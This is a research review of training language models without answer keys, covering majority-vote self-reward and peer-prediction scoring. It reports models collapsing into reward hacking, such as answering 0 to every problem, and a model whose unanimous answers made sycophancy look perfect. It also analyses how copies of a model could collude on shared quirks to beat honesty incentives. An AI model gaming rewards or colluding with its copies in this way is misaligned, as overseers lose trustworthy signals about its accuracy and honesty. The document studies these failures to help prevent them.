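Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of four standard tests without giving them the answers, then measured their accuracy on the same questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematics:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
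| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Average | 31.1% | 54.9% |

Average accuracy across the tests rose by 76% in relative terms. Training on one test also improved accuracy on the others, so the model had not just memorised answers. Its single answers became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On MATH-500, accuracy rose almost as fast as when the researchers trained the model on the true answers to the same problems.

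The gain on AIME is surprising, because the majority vote was initially right on only 37% of those problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call lucky hits. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten samples contain the answer 5 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 5, so two samples are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight get no reward, as they would with an answer key. On AIME, the original model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its samples, and 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

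Those figures also show that the share is not automatically calibrated. As a probability, 16.6% was far too low, because the vote was right 37% of the time. A developer could still use the share to rank answers, or correct it using questions with known answers.

### What the reward does to a true-or-false answer

The effect of training is easiest to calculate for a claim with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that a sample says "true". Two samples match if both say "true", which has probability p², or if both say "false", which has probability (1 − p)². Under a pairwise-agreement reward:

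expected reward = p² + (1 − p)²

The formula p² + (1 − p)² gives 0.50 when p is 50%, 0.58 when p is 70% and 0.82 when p is 90%. It reaches 1 only when p is 0% or 100%. Its slope is 2(2p − 1), which is positive above 50% and negative below, so training pushes p towards 100% if it starts above 50% and towards 0% if it starts below. At exactly 50% the slope is zero, but random variation in the samples soon moves p up or down.

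Majority voting has the same effect. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average training step for a vote among three samples. The step changes the log-odds of answering "true" by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of that answer. It always favors the answer the model already prefers, and it is largest when that answer has a probability of about 79% and shrinks near certainty. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar result for any number of answers. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

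This can improve a model's accuracy while ruining its confidence. Suppose a model's samples split 90 to 10 on half of a set of claims and 60 to 40 on the other half, and that the shares are calibrated, so the majority answer is right 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. Training then makes the model give its majority answer every time:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
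| Accuracy of a single answer | 67% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 75% | 75% |
| Brier score of the share | 0.165 | 0.25 |

A single answer becomes more accurate because the model no longer gives its minority answers, which were usually wrong. But the share is now 100% on every claim, including the quarter of claims where the answer is wrong, so the model's Brier score is no better than if it gave every claim 50%. The developer can no longer tell the claims that were at 90% before training from those that were at 60%, yet a test that reports only accuracy would show an improvement.

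### What happens in longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem. At first, accuracy on three other tests rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about double the original model's accuracy. Then agreement among the model's answers jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

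Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy under this reward. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) later observed this behaviour in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote reward. The model's accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. Every sample for each problem ended in 0, so each earned the full reward.

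The majority share can stop working as a confidence measure long before a model reaches this state. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the share while training Qwen2.5-7B by voting on the AIME 2024 problems. It rose much faster than in training with true answers and soon hit its upper limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The model gave consistent answers, but only 22.1% of them were right, compared with 62.7% for a model trained on the true answers. Yang and colleagues therefore dispute the favourable reading of lucky hits, and argue that the same mechanism makes a model settle too quickly on consistent answers.

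Better training settings delay the decline but don't seem to prevent it. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same large problem set as Shafayat and colleagues, varying the randomness of the samples, the size of the updates, the number of samples per problem and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every run. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. This model was small, as were the others that collapsed in these studies, so the results don't show how long a much larger model could train before collapsing.

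The two-answer calculation explains why a model becomes certain of its majority answer to each question, but not why it ends up giving the same answer to all of them. The collapse depends on the number of training questions, which is a clue to the cause. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable for 600 steps, but accuracy always fell with 512 or more.

Ding explains this as a race between settling individual answers and developing a preference shared by all of them. With many questions, each one supplies only a small part of the training signal, so the model settles its answer to each question slowly. But changes that affect all of the model's answers at once, such as a general preference for the answer 0, draw on the signal from every question. While most questions are still undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%, a small shared preference grows.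 The more questions there are, the longer they stay undecided, and the more time the shared preference has to grow until it determines the answers.

Ding tested this on a small neural network that learned which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. When Ding built the network so that no change could push all of its answers the same way, it never collapsed. The collapse returned once such a shared push was possible again. The theory was worse at predicting individual runs. It predicted almost no chance of collapse for one network that was confident from the start, but 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed.

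Training on a small question set protects accuracy, but not the confidence measure. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy held up, but it ended up giving the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes problems that a model solved by majority vote before training but could no longer solve afterward, and attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

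### Which models gain before they collapse

Rahman and colleagues compared models from two families on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. With majority-vote reward, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training showed lasting gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. This seems to conflict with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who raised the same Llama model from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. But Zuo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 500 questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 other problems, for longer, and used separate tests.

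A model's behaviour in ordinary training, with true answers, gives some indication of how it will fare when rewarded for agreeing with itself. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems and recorded when the reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach that level, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 percentage points in the process. Llama took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Neither improved much afterwards.

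Llama's fast rise looks like memorisation. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. On mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem. This helps explain the majority-voting results. A model that reaches its answers by sound reasoning can agree with itself more often by reasoning more reliably, but if its answers have little to do with its reasoning, it is easier to repeat an answer.

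A controlled experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this explanation. They prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before applying majority-vote reward. The voting stage worked after they trained the model on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, but not after they trained it on the same problems with only the final solutions. Training first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the benefit of the written-out reasoning but could not replace it. Faithfulness rose along with accuracy, though the training may have improved other abilities that also helped.

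Zuo and colleagues found a related pattern within MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to a lack of relevant prior knowledge. The voting reward brings out what a model can already do, so it helps least on problems the model knows little about.

He and colleagues turned this into a diagnostic. They train a model by majority vote until fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would have given. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that threshold also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. A developer can use the diagnostic only on questions with known answers, because the threshold, as they define it, compares the rewards with true answers, even though they describe the method as needing no labels.

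### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. This worked well because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test.

They also tried recording the original model's majority answers once and rewarding the model for matching them, so the target stayed fixed during training. Training became stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the feedback between a model and its own vote does more damage than wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they replaced true answers with a model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. But a fixed target doesn't protect the confidence measure, because the reward is still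 highest when the model gives the recorded answer every time.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the target harder to manipulate. In one version, the model answers a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the target for the other. In another, the targets come from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly because its weights are a moving average of the trained model's past weights. Training was more stable with both versions, and accuracy on mathematics was on average 3.31% higher than with other rewards based on a model's own outputs, though the gains were uneven. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the paraphrase version scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, against 89.8% for plain majority voting, but it did slightly worse than majority voting on AIME 2024.

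Neither version adds information from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the targets in the paraphrase version still come from the model being trained. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every paraphrase, and a model with a misconception will usually repeat it when the question is reworded. The slow teacher delays the feedback, but if the trained model settles on one answer, the teacher will eventually give the same answer.

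Another approach, used in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to reward a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, and otherwise to concentrate on ruling out unlikely answers. This reduces the noise from weak majorities but does not protect against a strong majority that is wrong. If a claim can only be true or false, ruling out one answer also means endorsing the other.

A developer can also reward the model for exploring other answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this incentive must be. In their simplest case, a model trained on a pairwise-agreement reward chooses between n possible answers to one question, where n is at least three. An extra term of strength c pulls the model towards giving all n answers equally often. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to one answer. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it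 always spreads its answers evenly. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28.

The gap between them means that a collapsed model needs a stronger pull to recover than a healthy one needs to stay healthy. Suppose one answer leads with share M and the other answers are equally common. The pull that exactly balances the agreement reward is:

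c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, this gives:

| Share of the leading answer | Pull that balances the reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

A model that still gives all ten answers equally often has a leading share of 10%, and any pull above 0.10 keeps it there. If a model already gives one answer 99% of the time, a pull of 0.20 lowers the leading share only to about 76%, where the reward and the pull balance. Getting back to 10% takes a pull above 0.28, because the share has to pass through 50%, where the reward opposes the pull most strongly. A weaker pull is therefore enough if it is applied early in training, before one answer dominates.

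For two answers, the same equation gives a balancing pull of 2M(1 − M), which is highest at 50%, so the gap between the thresholds disappears. With a pull of 0.32, claims whose majority shares start at 55% and 95% both settle at 80%. With any pull above 0.50, both settle at 50%. The incentive prevents false certainty, but the share no longer shows how sure the model originally was.

Hwang and Hwang also study a bonus for rare answers, which they were able to test on a real model. Each sample earns an extra c × log(1/share), where the share is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. If seven samples in a group of eight agree, the eighth misses the majority reward of 1 but gets a bonus that is c × log 7 larger than each of the others gets. It earns more in total if c is above 1/log 7, or 0.514. This threshold applies if the developer adds the bonus before a common step that rescales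 the rewards within each group. If she adds it afterwards, c must be about 1.38 to prevent collapse and 1.55 to reverse it.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the original majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had settled on one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems it had not already settled at the start. With a bonus of 0.6 added before rescaling, it did so for at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after rescaling did not prevent the collapse, as the theory predicts.

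The bonus kept correct answers among the model's samples but did not help the model choose them. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it, but single answers were right 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a question considered alone, an incentive that treats all answers alike never changes their order of popularity, so it can't correct a wrong majority. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The same method gave 60.3% for the model before any of this training.

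Ding tested a reward for giving both possible answers equally often across all questions. The reward stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network split its answers evenly according to some feature of the inputs unrelated to the task.

### From problems with answers to claims without them

The same loss of confidence information occurs with claims that never resolve. The reward depends only on how often the model's answers match each other, so training would turn a 60 to 40 split on a claim about the next century's pandemics into 100 to 0, just as it does on a mathematics problem.

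The case for expecting better answers is much weaker. Lucky hits depend on wrong answers being scattered, but on a true-or-false claim every wrong sample gives the same answer. If the vote is wrong, the reward goes to every wrong sample and no right one. A vote that is right on 37% of such claims would give correct rewards on 37% of them, not 92%. In the results of Zuo and colleagues, most models gained least on GPQA, the only multiple-choice test of the four. This fits the concern, but GPQA also tests scientific knowledge more than the others do, which could equally explain the difference.

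Agreement is also weaker evidence of truth on such claims than on calculations. When several methods of calculation give the same number, that number is more credible, because separate errors would rarely produce the same result. But if 19 of 20 samples from a model state that a Victorian liberal would have counted schooling among the necessaries of life, they may reflect a view that is common in its training texts, in which case the share of matching answers measures how one-sided those texts are.

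A developer might ask a model for numerical credences and reward samples that state the same number. None of these experiments did this, but the incentive is similar. A model that says 60%, 70% and 80% in different samples would get more reward by always saying 70%. It could also give the same credence to every claim, which would be the equivalent of answering 0 to every problem.

The developer would catch that extreme case by comparing answers across claims, without knowing any outcomes. The milder failure, in which the model becomes certain of its original majority answers, is harder to detect. The model still gives different answers to different claims, and it can pass a negation check by answering "true" to a claim and "false" to its opposite. In the mathematics experiments, researchers used the answer key to see when accuracy began to fall and stop training early. On claims that never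 resolve, the developer would see only rising agreement, which would also occur if the model were improving.

If she wants to use the share as a credence, she can measure it on a copy of the model that she never trains for agreement. She could then train another copy to output that share, scoring its answers against the fixed copy's samples with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Pres and colleagues similarly kept a model's coin flips fixed and trained only its statements about them. The trained copy would accurately report how often the fixed copy outputs "true", but that share could still be far from the probability that the claim is true.

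## Rewarding models for predicting one another, and collusion among copies

Majority voting rewards a model for giving a popular answer, so a model that answers 0 to every question can earn full marks. Peer prediction scoring methods are meant to prevent this by rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict another participant's answer. Researchers first developed these methods to collect honest reviews, labels and grades from people when nobody could check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts one of these methods to evaluate and train language models.

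### Paying for information

Each round has three roles. The source gives the answer that earns the score. The target answers the same question without seeing the source's answer. The expert, a separate model that can be much weaker than the other two, estimates how likely the target was to give its answer, first without and then with the source's answer. The score is:

score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

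The participants take turns as source and target. Qiu and colleagues prepare the expert by giving it three earlier questions with both participants' answers, presented as the work of two students called Alice and Bob. They then give it the new question, with or without Alice's answer, and a program computes the probability that the expert would write exactly what Bob wrote.

Suppose the question is whether a claim is true. The expert starts at 50% for the target saying "true". It has learned that the two participants agree 80% of the time, so it moves to 80% when the source says "true". With logarithms to base 2, which measure information in bits, the source earns 0.68 if the target says "true" and loses 1.32 if the target says "false". The average is 0.28 bits per question, compared with one bit for the result of a fair coin flip.

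A source that answers "true" to every question scores zero, because its answer gives the expert no information and the two probabilities are equal. The score is also zero if all participants always answer "true", because the expert is already certain of the target's answer and the source can't improve the prediction.

Both calculations assume that the expert has adjusted to the habit. If the expert still expects honest answers and only one source starts saying "true" every time, that source matches the target half of the time and loses 0.32 bits per question on average. But if all the participants start saying "true" every time at once, each gains 0.68 bits per question until the expert adjusts, which is more than twice the score for honest answers.

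### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The theorem requires each participant's answer to be private, and all participants and experts to start with the same beliefs (a shared prior) about how likely each combination of answers is. The scoring program doesn't need to know this prior.

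The proof rests on mutual information, the average number of bits that one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Distorting private answers can't add information, so participants can't raise the score that way, either alone or together.

However, if every participant says the opposite of what it thinks, the expert can predict one answer from another as well as if all were honest, so the score is again 0.28 bits. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) note in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that no method can distinguish this kind of inversion from honesty without outside information. A single extra fact may be enough, such as which of the two answers should be more common.

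A second theorem by Qiu and colleagues relaxes the assumption of a shared prior. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts whose priors are drawn independently from one population. Sampling the same model more often doesn't provide independent priors.

In both theorems, a participant is "honest" if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. If several copies of a model have learned the same misconception, each copy's answer helps to predict the others', and the score rewards them as it would if the answer were correct.

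### When the participants are copies

A developer training one model would probably use copies of it, or several samples from it, as the participants. In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by deviating alone, but an update to shared weights changes all the copies at once. If an answer scores well, every copy becomes more likely to give similar answers in the next round. The developer therefore needs to know which joint behaviour earns the highest score.

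The theorem addresses this only for behaviour based on the participants' private answers, and copies have more than that in common. Suppose an arbitrary feature of a question's wording tips every copy towards "true" on half of the questions and towards "false" on the rest, and the expert can't foresee which. The source's answer then reveals the target's, so the expert's probability for the target's answer rises from 50% to 100%. The source scores 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits for an honest answer, even if the copies don't intend this or communicate.

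Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this point in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). Their example is students who grade each other's essays. Students can see at a glance how long an essay is, and if they all grade by length, their grades will agree perfectly. The proof covers any scoring method that uses only the reports and no prior information about their statistical pattern. If such a method gives one pattern a higher score than another, then in some situations reports of an irrelevant signal, such as length, will have the higher-scoring pattern. The method can't distinguish which signal the reports came from, so it can't guarantee that honest reports of the useful signal will score highest.

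Honesty does have some protection at the start of training. When nearly all samples follow the copies' own views, a sample that follows the quirk matches the others only half of the time and scores worse than an honest one. To see when this changes, let q be the share of samples that follow the quirk and a the rate at which honest samples agree. The chance of matching another sample is:

- 0.5 + 0.5q for a sample that follows the quirk
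- 0.5q + a(1 − q) for an honest sample

As long as the expert treats agreement as more likely than disagreement, the quirk scores higher once q exceeds 1 − 0.5/a. This threshold falls from 37.5% with 80% agreement to 17% with 60% agreement. The protection is therefore weakest where the copies have little idea of the answer, as they often will for claims that never resolve.

A developer can also bypass the protection by accident. If she trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest average score, she is comparing whole groups of copies. A group that earns a full bit per question will beat an honest group that earns 0.28 bits, even if training was unlikely to produce the higher-scoring group.

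Arbitrary agreement would score higher if models stated numerical credences. If the expert considers ten possible credences equally likely, copies that always match each other score 3.3 bits, whether the credence they state is well founded or arbitrary. The experiments described below scored worded answers or choices between options, so they don't show how often copies would agree on arbitrary credences.

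### Restoring truthful answers with a tiny expert

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, after discarding the answer keys. They first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they generated answers with four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with a frozen expert of only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

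This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. The result is the best evidence that peer prediction can improve truthfulness without known answers, and that the expert can be far weaker than the model being trained.

The conditions were favourable, though. Three of the four participants were honest, and the damaged model could already answer many of the questions correctly before the deceptive fine-tuning. The same training had little effect on undamaged models. Qiu and colleagues also prepared the pairs in advance, so the trained model's changed behaviour never fed back into its own reward. A developer who kept generating pairs from the latest version of the model would create that feedback.

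Further tests varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored better when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored better when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

For the small expert, Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. Honesty scored higher overall in every mixture. This is the comparison that matters for an equilibrium, but it doesn't show what happens when copies switch together. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

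In another experiment, they measured how well the scores predicted which answers were correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows correlations with correctness for peer prediction and for a model of the same size as the expert that judged the answers directly:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
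| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that can't explain why some are negative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends heavily on the source's answer, while a strong one can often solve the problem itself. This could explain why the score becomes less useful as the expert grows, but not why the 7B expert favoured wrong answers. They recommend testing candidate experts on questions with known answers, but the expert that does best on those questions may not be the best one for claims that never resolve.

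The subject matters too. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy by subject, they found these correlations:

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

They suspect that participants' priors differ less in the sciences. Another possible reason is that, as with majority voting, agreement is better evidence of truth in calculations than in recalled facts. Whatever the cause, the difference is a problem for scoring claims that never resolve. A claim about Victorian liberals, for example, has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, and in the humanities the score gave almost no information about accuracy.

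### Sixty-four samples of one model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tested peer prediction directly among copies. Each question went to 64 samples of the same model, and each sample gave an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. The reward was the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers, and the other rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

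information score = log(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

If 40 of the 64 samples say "true" when the group predicted 50%, each "true" scores 0.22 (using natural logarithms) and each "false" scores -0.29. In the form that Mytsyk and colleagues used, the scores in a group always add up to zero, so the copies can't raise their average by coordinating. If all 64 give the same answer and predict it with certainty, each scores zero.

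To reduce sycophancy, Mytsyk and colleagues used a reward computed among copies of the model to train SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. On 100 other questions, the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the opinion was present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead reduced the share of changed answers to 5%, a similar result.

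On the same questions, only one of four other models, Phi-3-mini, improved significantly, and only with the prompt format used in training. The task also suits the method, because SmolLM3 could often answer correctly when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Training lowered its accuracy on those prompts by two points. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their theory implies nothing about correctness and that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

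They also prove that, in a very large group, no shared rule for turning private views into answers can get a higher information score than honesty. Saying the opposite of every belief gets the same score as honesty, as it does with Qiu and colleagues' score. Any mixture of honesty and inversion loses information and scores lower, so a model that starts mostly honest should have no incentive to drift towards inversion.

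Even so, two training runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to everything. One used the information score alone, and the other trained Phi-3-mini with the full reward. Such a model is never swayed by the user, so measured sycophancy fell to zero and looked perfect. The problem was visible in the accuracy, which was near 50%, and Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to choose an earlier version of Phi-3-mini by hand.

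Their explanation is that predictions can lag behind answers. While an answer is spreading through the group faster than the samples predict, it is more common than predicted and earns extra reward. Once all the samples give that answer and predict it, they all receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model back toward other answers. A payoff of zero for unanimous answers therefore doesn't prevent a model from becoming unanimous.

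In a comparison with other peer-prediction methods, equilibrium theorems did not predict which rewards would work, which is a further reason not to rely on them. One alternative guarantees that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, but it didn't significantly reduce the influence of users' opinions. Another, the Peer Truth Serum, lacks that guarantee and worked about as well as the original method. However, each method had only one run, and the rewards that failed were also noisier.

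### How people responded

Researchers had already found that people don't always settle on the honest equilibrium. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for a Halloween game. In each round, every player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house that gave out both in known proportions. The players then told a clown which they had received, and the clown paid them according to how their claims compared.

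In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Honest play paid $0.91 on average, while claiming M&M's every time paid $1.50 if all three did it. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. The share of games in which all three always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. In a second version, everyone claiming gummy bears paid the same as everyone claiming M&M's, which should have made it harder to coordinate. The players still settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, in 36% of games.

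This payment rule rewarded uniform answers more than honest ones, which the score of Qiu and colleagues does not. A later version is closer to that score, because uniform claims earned only $0.15 while honesty earned $0.50 on average. Fewer than 2% of those games settled on uniform claims, but none settled on honesty either. When Gao and colleagues paid each worker a flat $0.90 per round, with no comparison between players, two thirds of the workers were honest throughout.

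They suggest that honesty was the easiest choice when no other choice brought a higher reward. In this game, lying took no more effort than telling the truth, and the same players met repeatedly, so the results may not hold where honest answers take work or partners change. However, in *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran online polls on topics such as future events and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets.

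There is little evidence from people about how well peer prediction works on long-term questions. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an attempt to test it on long-term forecasts, but the attempt produced no convincing results.

### Comparing answers across questions

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early peer-prediction methods often rewarded uninformative answers more than honest ones. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) showed how to modify the original method so that it rewards honesty most. Other researchers compared participants on several questions at once.

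The simplest of these multi-task mechanisms is Correlated Agreement. A participant earns 1 if its answer matches its peer's answer to the same question, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's answer to a different question. Two participants who always say "true" gain 1 and lose 1 each time, so they earn 0. Honest participants who agree 80% of the time, with "true" and "false" equally common, earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average.

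A later mechanism, from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), uses the determinant of a table of how often each pair of answers occurs. It needs only four true-or-false questions, and its guarantee is stronger. Honesty maximises a participant's expected payment whatever the others do, which seems to solve the problem of copies.

But the guarantee compares honesty only with other ways of reporting the same private signal. The next table gives the average value of each measure for the earlier example, in which honest participants agree 80% of the time. In the last column, the copies follow a shared quirk that is unrelated to the truth:

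| Measure | All honest | All say "true" | All say the opposite | Shared quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching answers | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Qiu and colleagues' score, in bits | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Correlated Agreement | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Determinant of the table | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The last three measures don't reward a constant answer, which is an advantage over majority voting. But all four reward the quirk more than honesty. The quirk gives different answers to different questions, so it looks like information when judged from the answers alone.

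*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) describes a recent result showing that, under the determinant mechanism, a participant can't gain even by coordinating its own answers across questions. The result assumes that the other participants treat every question the same way and don't react to earlier ones. Copies that change together during training would break that assumption.

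*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) studies which measures of information resist manipulation. Under attack, a measure with a fixed upper limit still distinguished good answers from bad ones in 70% to 77% of comparisons, while other approaches could fall towards 50%, which is chance. This is a good reason to avoid unbounded logarithmic scores, but in the example above the bounded measure would give the same values as Correlated Agreement, including 0.50 for the quirk.

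Feng and colleagues studied participants that learn from their rewards. They prove that participants can meet a general requirement of good learning, having no regret about their past choices, without being honest. For example, two participants could meet it by following a fixed sequence of answers that ignores what they know. A narrower class of learners, which choose strategies by their accumulated rewards, does converge to either honesty or complete inversion under Correlated Agreement. This is encouraging for training, but the learners could choose only between honesty, inversion, always answering "true" and always answering "false", so they had no option to adopt a shared quirk.

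### Mixed model families and frozen experts

A developer could use models from several companies as participants. These models don't share weights, so an arbitrary quirk in one is less likely to appear in the others. Qiu and colleagues tested their score on equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and again found that weaker experts were better at exposing deception. This is evidence that the score does more than reward similarity to an honest majority.

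Mixing model families offers less protection against misconceptions, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a company or architecture. More accurate models also agree more on their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

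How much this matters depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the six could be set aside, and the other four came from shared conventions or rules of thumb, such as a standard modelling assumption in chemistry. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found high-confidence errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, though its sample was too small to rule out chance. Shared conventions are probably more common on historical and political claims than in mathematics, and the developer can't identify them without outcomes.

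Another option is to freeze the expert, as Qiu and colleagues did in their training experiment. An expert whose weights never change can't gradually adopt the participants' habits or learn to favour them. But it also can't learn that a habit has become predictable, except from the few earlier answers in its prompt. In the first example, copies that all said "true" scored 0.68 bits for as long as the expert predicted honest answers. An expert that keeps learning would stop rewarding that habit and any quirk it could recognise from the question. It would also stop rewarding true answers it had learned to predict, which leaves less reward for honesty.

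Freezing the targets would deal more directly with joint updates. The developer could record answers from earlier models once and score the trained model only on how well it helps to predict them. The trained copies could then no longer earn reward by changing together, because the targets would be fixed. However, the model would learn to be informative about what the earlier models believed, including their mistakes. Rewarding a model for matching its own recorded majority answers has a similar drawback.

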